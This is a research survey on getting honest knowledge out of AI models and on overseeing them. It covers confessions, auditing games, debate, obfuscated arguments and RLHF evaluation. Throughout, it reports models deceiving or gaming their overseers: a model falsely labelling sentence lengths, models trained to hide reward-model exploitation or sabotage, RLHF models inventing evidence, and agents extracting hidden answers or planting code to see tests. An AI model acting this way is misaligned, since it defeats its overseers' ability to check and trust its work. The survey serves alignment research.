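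Some of the labels were doubtful too. After the password-locked model gave a solution, the researchers had it continue the conversation as the user. The simulated user called wrong solutions wrong 77% of the time, but it also called correct solutions wrong 40% of the time, so it is unclear how often this model believed its wrong answers.

The team also tried to train a separate "honest-only" persona that would share the assistant's knowledge without its habits, but this did no better than ordinary honesty training. The two personas affected each other, so the honest one still sometimes lied. *Split Personality Training* (2026) pursues a similar idea, on the grounds that a persona inside the model, unlike an external oracle, has direct access to the model's internal states.

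### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a separate confession after its answer, listing the instructions it should have followed and whether it followed them. A reward model scores the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a violation.

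In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of other lengths and put a false "(12)" or "(18)" after each, then admitted in its confession that it hadn't met the requirement.

Averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This percentage is based on all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If it had misbehaved in half of them, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of its violations, and if it had misbehaved in a fifth, 22%. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to confess to confusion, such as over an ambiguous instruction.

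The training used no labels showing which answers broke the rules. It relied on the assumption, which Christiano had also considered, that telling the truth is less work than making up a story that will satisfy a judge. OpenAI tested this by using a weak model to score both answers and confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the weak judge, so its answers scored higher while getting worse. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its violations.

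This is direct evidence that honesty can be the easier policy to learn, even under a judge that the model can fool. But it covers a favourable kind of question, because the judge can check a confession about a letter's word count against the letter itself. If the confession depended on a fact outside the transcript, the judge could assess only its plausibility, and an instrumental policy could score as well as an honest one. OpenAI also describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

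### Auditing for a hidden objective

In an auditing game, investigators must find out what is wrong with a model without knowing what to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, built the model that Wang and colleagues later used in their hidden-objective setting. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as supposedly giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. It also exploited biases that this second stage had never rewarded.

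The result is close to a planted instrumental policy, because the model does whatever it predicts its evaluators will score highly. This shows that a language model can learn such a policy and apply it to new cases, but not how often ordinary training would produce one, since the researchers described the biases to the model and rewarded it for using them.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Such games are meant to answer the question "Did our audit catch everything?" (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*). An audit of an ordinary model can't answer it, because nobody has a list of what there was to find. Sheshadri, Gupta and others have since released an open copy of the model for other researchers, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

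A tool that works on one model may not work on others, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or deference to whatever the user believes. All the models deny their hidden behaviour when asked directly. An AI investigator then examined them with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to generate a wide variety of prompts that could provoke the hidden behaviour.

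Models were also easier to audit when they had learned the behaviour from written documents rather than demonstrations, and harder to audit when they had been trained more thoroughly not to confess. Nobody knows which of these models a model with a naturally occurring behaviour would resemble, so the success rate for such behaviours is uncertain. Anthropic ran another blind game with three models that it had trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. It calls them "overt" because it didn't train them to evade audits or make the sabotage hard to detect.

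### Secrets that already have names

Planted secrets may be easier to recover than natural ones. Narrow training can leave traces in a model's activations that are unusually easy to read, so some of the secret-keeping models used to test oracles were trained on data that was 90% ordinary conversation. The models' lies may also be shallow. The same models can identify those lies in another context, which suggests this.

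A deeper limit is that every secret in these experiments is a human concept that the researchers could write down beforehand, whether a word, a sum, an instruction or an objective. The methods depend on this to different degrees. A labelled probe needs examples of the concept, an oracle needs a question that mentions it, and a confession needs an instruction to compare with the model's conduct. Even the encrypted instruction expresses a familiar idea in plain English, which the overseer can't read only because they lack the key.

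Christiano and colleagues worried most about mismatches in which people lack the concept a model uses. Suppose a model predicts how proteins fold by tracking a property that chemists have never defined. No one could label examples of the property or ask an oracle about it. A natural language autoencoder's description might still reflect the property, but only through a combination of existing words. The reconstructor could learn what that combination stands for while human readers took it to mean something else, and checking the description's individual claims wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding.

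Success on planted secrets therefore supports a narrower claim, that when a model represents a fact in terms people share, methods trained on other questions can often, though not reliably, recover it. Testing the harder case, where people don't share the model's terms, would require a measure of success other than matching a label. In their chess study, Schut and colleagues judged an extracted concept by whether grandmasters who learned it chose better moves. Christiano's StarCraft proposal would allow a similar test, in which researchers ask the model to explain its play and measure whether people who believe the explanations win more games.

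## Methods that extend what an overseer can check

Most work on scalable oversight tries to expand what an overseer can check, whereas probes, oracles and honesty training try to get knowledge out of a model without first making her better informed. Under Christiano's definition, a fact becomes accessible once the overseer can check it using other accessible facts. An assistant that supplies those other facts can therefore make more facts accessible to her.

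### Amplification and debate

In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and delegating those to AI models. Suppose a manager is deciding whether to buy a smaller company and can't read all 40,000 of its contracts. She can ask one copy of a model which contracts lapse if the company changes hands, ask another what those contracts earn, and combine the answers herself. Developers then train a new model to imitate the manager working with her assistants. Copies of the new model become her assistants in the next round, where she again only has to judge how a few answers fit together.

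In debate, two models argue against each other before a human judge. Beth Barnes, who tested the method at OpenAI, told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, that it is closely related to amplification. Both methods break a question nobody can judge into smaller ones that people can, but a debate follows only one branch. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one model writing a large change to a program and another reviewing it for errors. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for some input. The author traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that calls a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the program uses a different version, so the judge only has to check the version number.

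If each exchange in a debate halves the disputed part of the argument, 20 exchanges narrow a dispute over about a million steps to a single step. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle much harder problems this way than it could alone, assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power.

The judge in the programming example lacked only information. She knew what a library version was, so she could settle the dispute once the debaters had led her to it. An overseer may also lack the concepts a claim depends on. Someone who has never studied chemistry could read the decisive line in an argument about protein folding and be unable to tell whether it was right.

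### Knowledge without an argument

Christiano, who had developed amplification, wrote in 2020 that he didn't find it very plausible for either method to be enough by itself. He thought amplification addressed some of the most obvious differences between people and the models they train, such as speed, size and experience. But he expected it to fail on trained intuitions with no argument behind them, such as a feeling that one tower of cards is more stable than another.

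Splitting up the question may not recover this knowledge. The manager could ask her assistants for the height of each tower and the angle of each card, but the feeling came from seeing many towers, and she may not know which measurements matter or how to combine them. If she and her assistants never produce the answer, a model that imitates them won't learn it. A model trained directly on which towers fell could use that knowledge, so the imitating model would still be at a competitive disadvantage. Debate has the same problem, because a debater with this kind of knowledge has no chain of steps to show the judge.

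When a reader asked about knowledge that amplification might never produce, Christiano pointed to the judgements people need to keep their options open, such as whether anyone is manipulating them and which technologies are valuable. His reason was that a model's answers might depend on internal features justified only by trial and error.

### Learning the prior

A month later, Christiano proposed a method called learning the prior, and said he had become more optimistic. The method lets people learn from the data without needing an argument for each thing they learn. Developers have a set $D$ of questions $x$ with known answers $y$, and another set $D^*$ of questions whose answers they want. Normally they would fit a neural network to $D$ and apply it to $D^*$, so the new answers would depend on the network's own prior. Christiano wanted the answers to depend instead on people's sense of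 what is plausible.

Developers search for background material $Z$, such as a few pages of rules of thumb and numerical estimates, that maximises

$$\log \mathrm{Prior}(Z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log f(y\mid x,Z).$$

$\mathrm{Prior}(Z)$ is the probability that people give to $Z$ before seeing the data, and $f(y\mid x,Z)$ is the probability that a person would give to answer $y$ if she took $Z$ to be true. Asking people about every question and every candidate $Z$ would take too long, so developers train a model to imitate people's judgements. The first term is lower for material that people find far-fetched, and the sum is higher for material that leads them to the known answers. By Bayes' rule, the total ranks each $Z$ as a person would after updating on all of $D$, although nobody has to consider more than one example at a time.

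People then use the best $Z$ to answer a random sample of questions from $D^*$, and a final model learns from their answers and answers the rest. This model never has to generalize to a new kind of question, because its training questions also come from $D^*$. Generalization from $D$ to $D^*$ depends on $Z$ and on how people apply it.

Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, which uses another name for the same method, explains it with photographs of dogs. The people labelling them know what dogs are but can't name every breed. In the labelled photographs every husky stands on snow, while some of the new photographs show huskies on grass. Two sets of instructions might fit the old labels equally well. With invented scores in bits (logarithms to base 2), the comparison could look like this:

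| Instructions | Fit to the labels | People's prior | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Husky" means a dog on snow | −12 | −25 | −37 |
| "Husky" means a dog with this coat | −12 | −6 | −18 |

With 100 labelled photographs, a fit of −12 means that people given the instructions assign a typical correct label a probability of about 92%. Both rules fit the data equally well, but people find it much more plausible that a breed's name refers to the dog than to the ground. The 19-bit difference makes the coat rule $2^{19}$, or about half a million, times as probable. A network trained directly on the photographs might well learn the snow rule, since white pixels along the bottom are easy to detect.

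The data can still outweigh people's judgment. Suppose some photographs showed poodles on snow with the label "husky", and the coat rule gave that label a probability of 2%. Each of these photographs would add about 5.5 bits more to the coat rule's total than to the snow rule's, so four would reverse the ranking.

For the towers of cards, $Z$ might state that a tower usually falls if its lowest cards lean beyond a certain angle, and give that angle. The rule's fit to past towers would support it, so nobody would need to derive it from physics. The final model would still imitate people, as a human simulator does, but those people would have been told about the patterns in the data. Barnes describes the aim as answers like those a person would give after learning from all the model's data.

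The dog labellers lacked only information, because they already understood coats, ears and tails. Barnes is less sure how to help a person understand instructions about protein folding.

### Searching for Z

Finding a good $Z$ is difficult even in the dog example. Developers train a network by calculating how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, but no such calculation exists for changing a word in a long text. Barnes suggests people could propose descriptions of the breeds and a model could learn to generate more like them. Christiano thought finding $Z$ might be much harder than fitting a network directly, which would make the method uncompetitive.

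Another obstacle is length. Christiano thought that writing down complex beliefs might take a text many orders of magnitude larger than the model $f$. He proposed having another model hold the text and produce parts of it on request, explaining each complicated idea through slightly simpler ones until a person could follow. Amplification or debate would help people find and judge the relevant parts. Learning the prior would supply knowledge that amplification or debate misses, but it would also depend on them to work.

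$Z$ could also be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as a note that neuron 327 detects dog ears. Such a network can do tasks that are hard to describe in words. A blind person could classify the photographs by reading off which detectors were active, whereas with written instructions she would have to work through the calculations pixel by pixel.

However, the notes could be false. Someone could label a snow detector "husky detector", and the label would fit the old photographs just as well. People could notice that this detector takes no input from the detectors for ears, tail or coat, and give the labelled network a low prior. They can do this because they know what recognising a husky should involve. They wouldn't know which connections to expect for a property that chemists have never defined.

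*Notes on Learning the Prior* reports that Christiano later moved away from a separate model that explains everything the network knows. He came to think that $Z$ would have to reflect the structure of the network itself, which brings the method close to interpreting the network directly, with many of the same difficulties. The notes also quote Barnes, who said the researchers had nothing in mind "that actually seems like it would work", though she thought the direction was right.

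### Judging a library a few lines at a time

A person may need only a small part of a huge $Z$ to answer a particular question, but she has to judge all of it to estimate $\mathrm{Prior}(Z)$, and she can think about only a few statements at once. Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger examined this difficulty in "Learning the smooth prior" (2022), which *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains in detail.

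Suppose $Z$ contains 1,000 statements, each with a 99% chance of being true. If the statements are independent, the chance that all are true is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. If they are all true or all false together, that chance is 99%. The score therefore depends almost entirely on how the statements are related.

A statement could be closely related to a great many others, so it may not depend on only a handful. Irving's example starts with the statement that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf, and ends with the statement that ripe tomatoes are usually red. A language model could produce a long series of statements between these two, each only slightly different from the last. Neighbouring statements would be closely related even though the two ends were independent, and there would be no natural place to divide the series.

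A person could instead judge small groups of statements and use the results to calculate the probability that all the statements are true, but those judgments may not be enough to determine it. For example, suppose three claims about the roll of a fair four-sided die are that it shows 1 or 2, that it shows 1 or 3, and that it shows 1 or 4. Each claim has a 50% chance of being true. Any two are both true only when the die shows 1, which also makes the third true, so the probability is 25% for each pair and for all three. If the last claim is changed to "it shows 2 or 3", the probabilities for single claims and pairs stay the same, but all three can no longer be true.

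A dishonest debater could therefore cite correct figures for every pair and draw a false conclusion about the whole. Three claims are easy to examine together, but similar examples exist for groups of any size. Irving and Shah thought progress would require learning when such shortcuts fail, so that developers could add safety margins or rule out the arguments that exploit them.

Even if people find a good $Z$, the final model could still make rare but catastrophic mistakes. One reader imagined a model that is trained on $N$ answers and gives a catastrophic answer once in every $10N$ on average. It has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophe, and then about a 63% chance of causing at least one in the next $10N$ answers. Christiano agreed that his method ensures only good average behaviour. He regarded rare failures as a separate problem, which developers could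 work on once they could tell good answers from bad ones.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debate was supposed to work whenever an argument exists that people can follow one step at a time, however long it is. A model may need only a short computation to reach an answer, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a person can judge may be too long to write out. If rewriting a 10,000-step computation for people cubed its length, the new version would have a trillion steps. Debaters would have to use the short version to find the few parts of the long one that matter.

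*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported a flaw in this plan. A dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, but in which neither can find the mistake. Suppose the question is whether a very large number has prime factors smaller than itself. A standard test can show that it does without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that there is no such factor below $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without factoring the number, and that may be infeasible.

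One can build such arguments in formal logic without using large numbers. Someone defending a false claim $F$ can pick a statement $A$ that has an even chance of being true, and assert both "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". Exactly one of these is false. They then split each of them in the same way. After ten rounds the argument has 1,024 parts, one of which is false. A judge who checks 100 parts at random has about a 10% chance of finding it. Otherwise she sees 100 correct parts, as she would with an honest argument.

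Barnes and Christiano found the problem of obfuscated arguments in debates between people about physics. They chose judges who had answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly but had got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The researchers changed the rules to counter several other dishonest tactics. For example, debaters exploited ambiguous words by changing what they meant halfway through, so the researchers let an opponent question a copy of the debater who couldn't see the later argument. With human debaters, a teammate stood in for the copy. Obfuscated arguments survived these changes, and the researchers thought a debater could construct one for every physics question they had studied.

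Honest arguments didn't look very different. In two examples, the honest side had already made more than 20 claims with much of the argument still to come. To reach the right verdict, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

These judges lacked concepts as well as information. An expert who has solved many similar problems might recognise at once that one approach makes the calculation messy. She could explain the physics in terms a layperson understands, but the explanation would be much longer than her own reasoning and might have a different structure. If it contained a mistake, her expertise might not help her find it. She also could not easily convince the judge that an opponent's argument was suspicious, because her suspicion would rest on trained intuition, which is what gave rise to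 Christiano's doubts about debate.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) introduces a protocol in which an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation even if its opponent uses exponentially more. But the debater must write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. For a large program, this would mean documenting every part well enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

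The 2025 protocol keeps the shortcut of following one branch but gives the two models different jobs. A prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. An estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, accounting for how they depend on one another. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The models repeat this process on the chosen subclaim until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

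Suppose the prover makes ten subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator can report that one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its expected gain is

$$0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0.$$

The prover does no better by saying that 90% is too high, so the estimator can reject the conclusion without finding the mistake. If all ten subclaims were true and the prover knew it, the prover would gain 0.1 by saying that 90% was too low. The protocol gives later rounds more weight, so an honest prover's eventual gain outweighs anything it lost while the estimator was lying.

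This requires the honest argument to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\Pr[\text{conclusion wrong}]\le\rho\,\varepsilon,$$

where a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so $\rho$ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary, a 1% chance of error in each could make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so $\rho$ is 100.

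For an argument with $d$ levels of subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can expect to score at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on almost all questions. For any prover, honest or not, a suitable estimator can hold its average score to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin of error. With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, the honest score is at least $1/256$, or about 0.0039. A prover that is right 60% of the time can score at most about 0.0023 plus the margin. Developers could therefore tell from the average score whether training had worked, provided the margin was small enough.

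Keeping the margin $\eta$ small takes computation. In this example, each extra level divides the honest score by 4, so $\eta$ must also shrink by a factor of 4. The paper's bound on the size of the estimator grows with $1/\eta^2$, so it increases at least 16-fold per level. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step. The protocol takes less work than reading the whole argument only if $\rho$ is much smaller than the number of subclaims at each step.

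The guarantee for honest provers also assumes that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim it produces. If it can't, or if its argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a true conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. It protects people from false arguments, but they would lose the use of true knowledge that their rivals might act on, so the disadvantage Christiano described would remain. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. Three new co-authors traced the error to the definition of stability.

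How often stable arguments exist is an open question. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explains that they exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. But someone has to know that the evidence is independent. Ten studies that share a faulty instrument give much less support than ten independent ones, and a judge who doesn't understand the instrument may not see the connection.

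Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think the protocol solved the examples she and Christiano had originally given. She had always seen the difficulty as telling certain honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't do that. She also cited Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without seeing any translations. Such a model may get a sentence's meaning right but have no compact, stable argument for it. She thought that even a protocol that could detect when debaters are able to find a mistake would leave out knowledge that no human-understandable argument supports.

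The result depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the estimator knows what the prover knows. Irving explained that the two should therefore be the same model or very similar ones. Otherwise the prover could hide flaws from the estimator. The second is that the person at the end of the debate judges correctly. When a reader asked what would happen if people always rated negative-sounding claims as improbable, Irving agreed that systematic bias was a big issue, and gave the example of safety research, where people like to be optimistic about new schemes. A debate that ends with a biased judge would reward a model for predicting the bias, as training on people's predictable mistakes does.

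### Tests with weaker judges

Experiments on oversight need judges who are weaker than the systems they judge. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted in late 2025 from an internal Anthropic document, says that people could still understand what models of that time were doing by reviewing it directly. Researchers have therefore mostly created the gap by using weak models as judges or by withholding information from human judges.

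According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, earlier studies, mostly with language models as both debaters and judges, show some positive signs that debate makes judgements on standard datasets more accurate. The implications depend on why the judge needs help. If the judge simply hasn't read a document, the debaters can solve the problem by quoting the right passage. Success would then show that debate can supply missing information, but not whether it helps a judge who could read the whole document and still not understand it.

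Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They treated oversight as a game and gave each model an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. The difference between two scores predicts how often each player wins. In a game that depended only on general ability, a player 400 points behind would win with probability

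$$\frac{1}{1+10^{400/400}}=\frac{1}{11}\approx 9\%.$$

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" proposes a framework for how a model's skill at an oversight game depends on its general ability. In this framework, skill stays flat while the model is too weak to play the game properly, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. The paper checks the framework on a modified version of Nim, a game of taking objects from piles, and then applies it to four oversight games.

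They used the results to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. For a system 400 points above the first overseer, their estimated success rates were:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fell further for stronger systems. Debate did much better than the others but still failed almost half the time. Adding links to the chain narrows each gap but creates more chances to fail. If four links each independently held 80% of the time, all four would hold 41% of the time.

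These figures combine different kinds of ignorance. In Mafia, a party game in which some players have secret roles, the overseer understands what the roles are and lacks only the information about who has them. An overseer looking for a backdoor in a program might overlook a line she would have understood, or read the right line and not recognise the technique. A single score for general ability can't separate these cases, so we can learn little from the 400-point gap about an overseer who lacks the necessary concepts.

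Protocols are also hard to compare. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that existing debate experiments don't generalise to other protocols. It proposes the agent score difference as a common measure of how strongly a mechanism favours telling the truth over deceiving. This is more relevant to training than the judge's accuracy alone, since a model learns from the scores it receives. But an advantage for truth on questions that researchers can score might disappear on questions where the judge can't follow the decisive step.

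Irving thought the experiments since the original work on obfuscated arguments had been too underpowered, in various ways, to detect the problem. Barnes wanted fewer, deeper experiments with well-trained human judges, and thought a protocol should produce the right answer with very high reliability. Many studies test only whether a protocol beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, but a protocol could raise accuracy from 60% to 70% and still reward a model for every falsehood in the remaining 30%.

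More accurate judging would not be enough to make debate work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls for a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees that training explores enough possible strategies. Exploration matters because training may never find an honest strategy, even if that strategy would win in theory.

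Jacob Pfau, who took part in the discussion with Barnes and Irving, suggested a test that comes closer to the hard case. Two debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem. The judge can't see the proof but has to decide whether it uses a particular second theorem. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so the judge can't answer the question by checking the steps. The debaters have to argue about which proof a textbook author would find natural, and that takes a mathematician's taste. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in this kind of debate.

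## Human evaluators and deployed systems on work that is hard to check

Ordinary training can unintentionally leave evaluators knowing less than the model, because raters often have only a few minutes for each answer. If Christiano's argument describes real training, models should do well on work that developers can score, but learn to produce whatever evaluators will accept on other work.

### Evaluators with a few minutes

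*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this, using real evaluators and models that were small even by 2024 standards. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model learns to earn high scores from a reward model.

On a reading task, the language model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The researchers hired 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions, many of them teachers, writers or editors. These evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. On a programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on test cases they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

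For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because the students' own tests were mostly simple. This reward predicted the students' verdicts better than correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49.

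Training raised the share of answers that evaluators approved by between 6 and 14 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. The evaluators also became worse judges:

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
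| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison uses the same questions. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than random guessing after the model was trained.

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while the earlier model's wrong programs usually failed the first test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which pushed evaluators towards relying on tests. The students spent slightly longer on these programs, so they hadn't become careless. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

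### What the model could read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, wanted to build on this work and found a problem in its code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them off after 482 during training. They used GPT-4o to compare the cut passages with the full ones, and it classified 86% to 88% of the questions as no longer having enough text to answer them. The reward model received no passage at all. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

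They then gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. With the newer model and the old cuts, accuracy hardly rose above chance, but it no longer fell as the reward went up.

Chandna and colleagues had the computing budget to correct only one of the three setups, and they didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. The programming task had a milder version of the fault, in which the code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues say the original researchers defended the limited information as part of a realistic evaluation, though the original paper hadn't mentioned it. Neither side disputes that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but they disagree about how much of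 this the experiment showed.

Christiano's argument concerns a model that has the answer and an overseer who doesn't. In the original training runs, the passages were cut, so the language model usually didn't have the answer either and could only make a guess sound good. The corrected version gave the passage to both models, so the reward model could favour true answers. The most informative test, which neither team reports trying, would give the whole passage to the language model but not to the reward model. If the language model then argued for answers it could tell were wrong, it would be following an instrumental policy.

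The same problem makes another of the 2024 results hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues took a probing method that had almost perfectly detected planted sabotage in another model, and found that it did no better than chance on their own model. They concluded that success on deliberately misleading models may not carry over to models that learn to mislead without anyone intending it. That may be right, but the probe could also have failed because the model lacked the knowledge the probe was meant to detect.

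### Research with and without a score

In the summer of 2026, two groups published studies in which Claude Opus 4.8 did research largely on its own. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), it had a score to improve. Teams of five agents tried to reduce one fault at a time, such as deception, sycophancy or giving in to prompts designed to get around refusals, in a small language model. For up to two days, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour and saw its score.

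The agents worked on three to five benchmarks for each fault. If the model scored $s_0$ on a benchmark before training and $s$ afterwards, the method closed a fraction

$$c=\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}$$

of the gap to a perfect score. A rise from 60% to 80% closes half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which punishes uneven progress. If a method closed 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 4% on another, the ordinary average would be 34% but the geometric mean only 16%.

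For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held in simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. That failure fits Christiano's worry about accessible proxies, but the other results show that several different proxies can be much better than one.

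Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans never saw a result and couldn't revise their proposals, and because the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

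In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same model work that had no score. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when tabular data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. An agent had six days for each question, \$3,000 of model use and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper on their question.

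The agents did all the engineering. They repaired rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, but the reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Both reviewers thought the agents' opening ideas were reasonable and close to their own first attempts. The agents then tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One planned to explore for at least 36 hours but stopped after five. The agents ran a reviewing tool on their own drafts, and when it rejected every version, they narrowed their claims and added caveats. Neither agent started again, though both had more than half of their model budget left. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

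The contrast supports half of the predicted pattern. The model did well when it could try something, see a score and try again, and badly when it had to judge for itself what counted as progress. But the papers either weren't shaped to win over their evaluators or failed to do so. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results, and the agents abandoned attractive claims that their experiments went against. Both agents did give too much weight to the most lenient of their outside reviewing tools, which was the closest they came to seeking a favourable verdict. The failures look more like poor research judgement than withheld knowledge.

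The two studies also differ in much more than scoring. One used short experiments on familiar problems, while the other required original work over several days. Only two papers went to review, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A cleaner experiment would give two groups of agents the same question and show a score to only one group.

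Chen and colleagues chose their tasks because benchmarks could measure success on them. They name eliciting latent knowledge as an example of work they left out, so their results don't show that agents could solve it.

### Cheating on the score

Even when work is scored, a model may find ways to raise its score without doing what people want. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) in Chen and colleagues' study. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the system that approved their code. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

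Cheating had a far larger effect when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model can complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would face.

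METR usually counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures reliable. Choosing between them would require knowing whether the model could have done the tasks honestly, and attempts in which it cheated don't show that.

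Someone who saw only the test results would have estimated a horizon more than 20 times as long as METR's standard figure. METR could correct the estimate because it could examine how the model had reached its answers. R&D World reports that OpenAI's documentation for the model acknowledges instances of "fabricating research results". A reader who sees only a finished research report may have no similar way to detect such fabrication.

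### Work that looks finished

People who use these systems for ordinary work make similar complaints. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, draws mostly on his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He often gave the models long, difficult tasks that no program could easily check.

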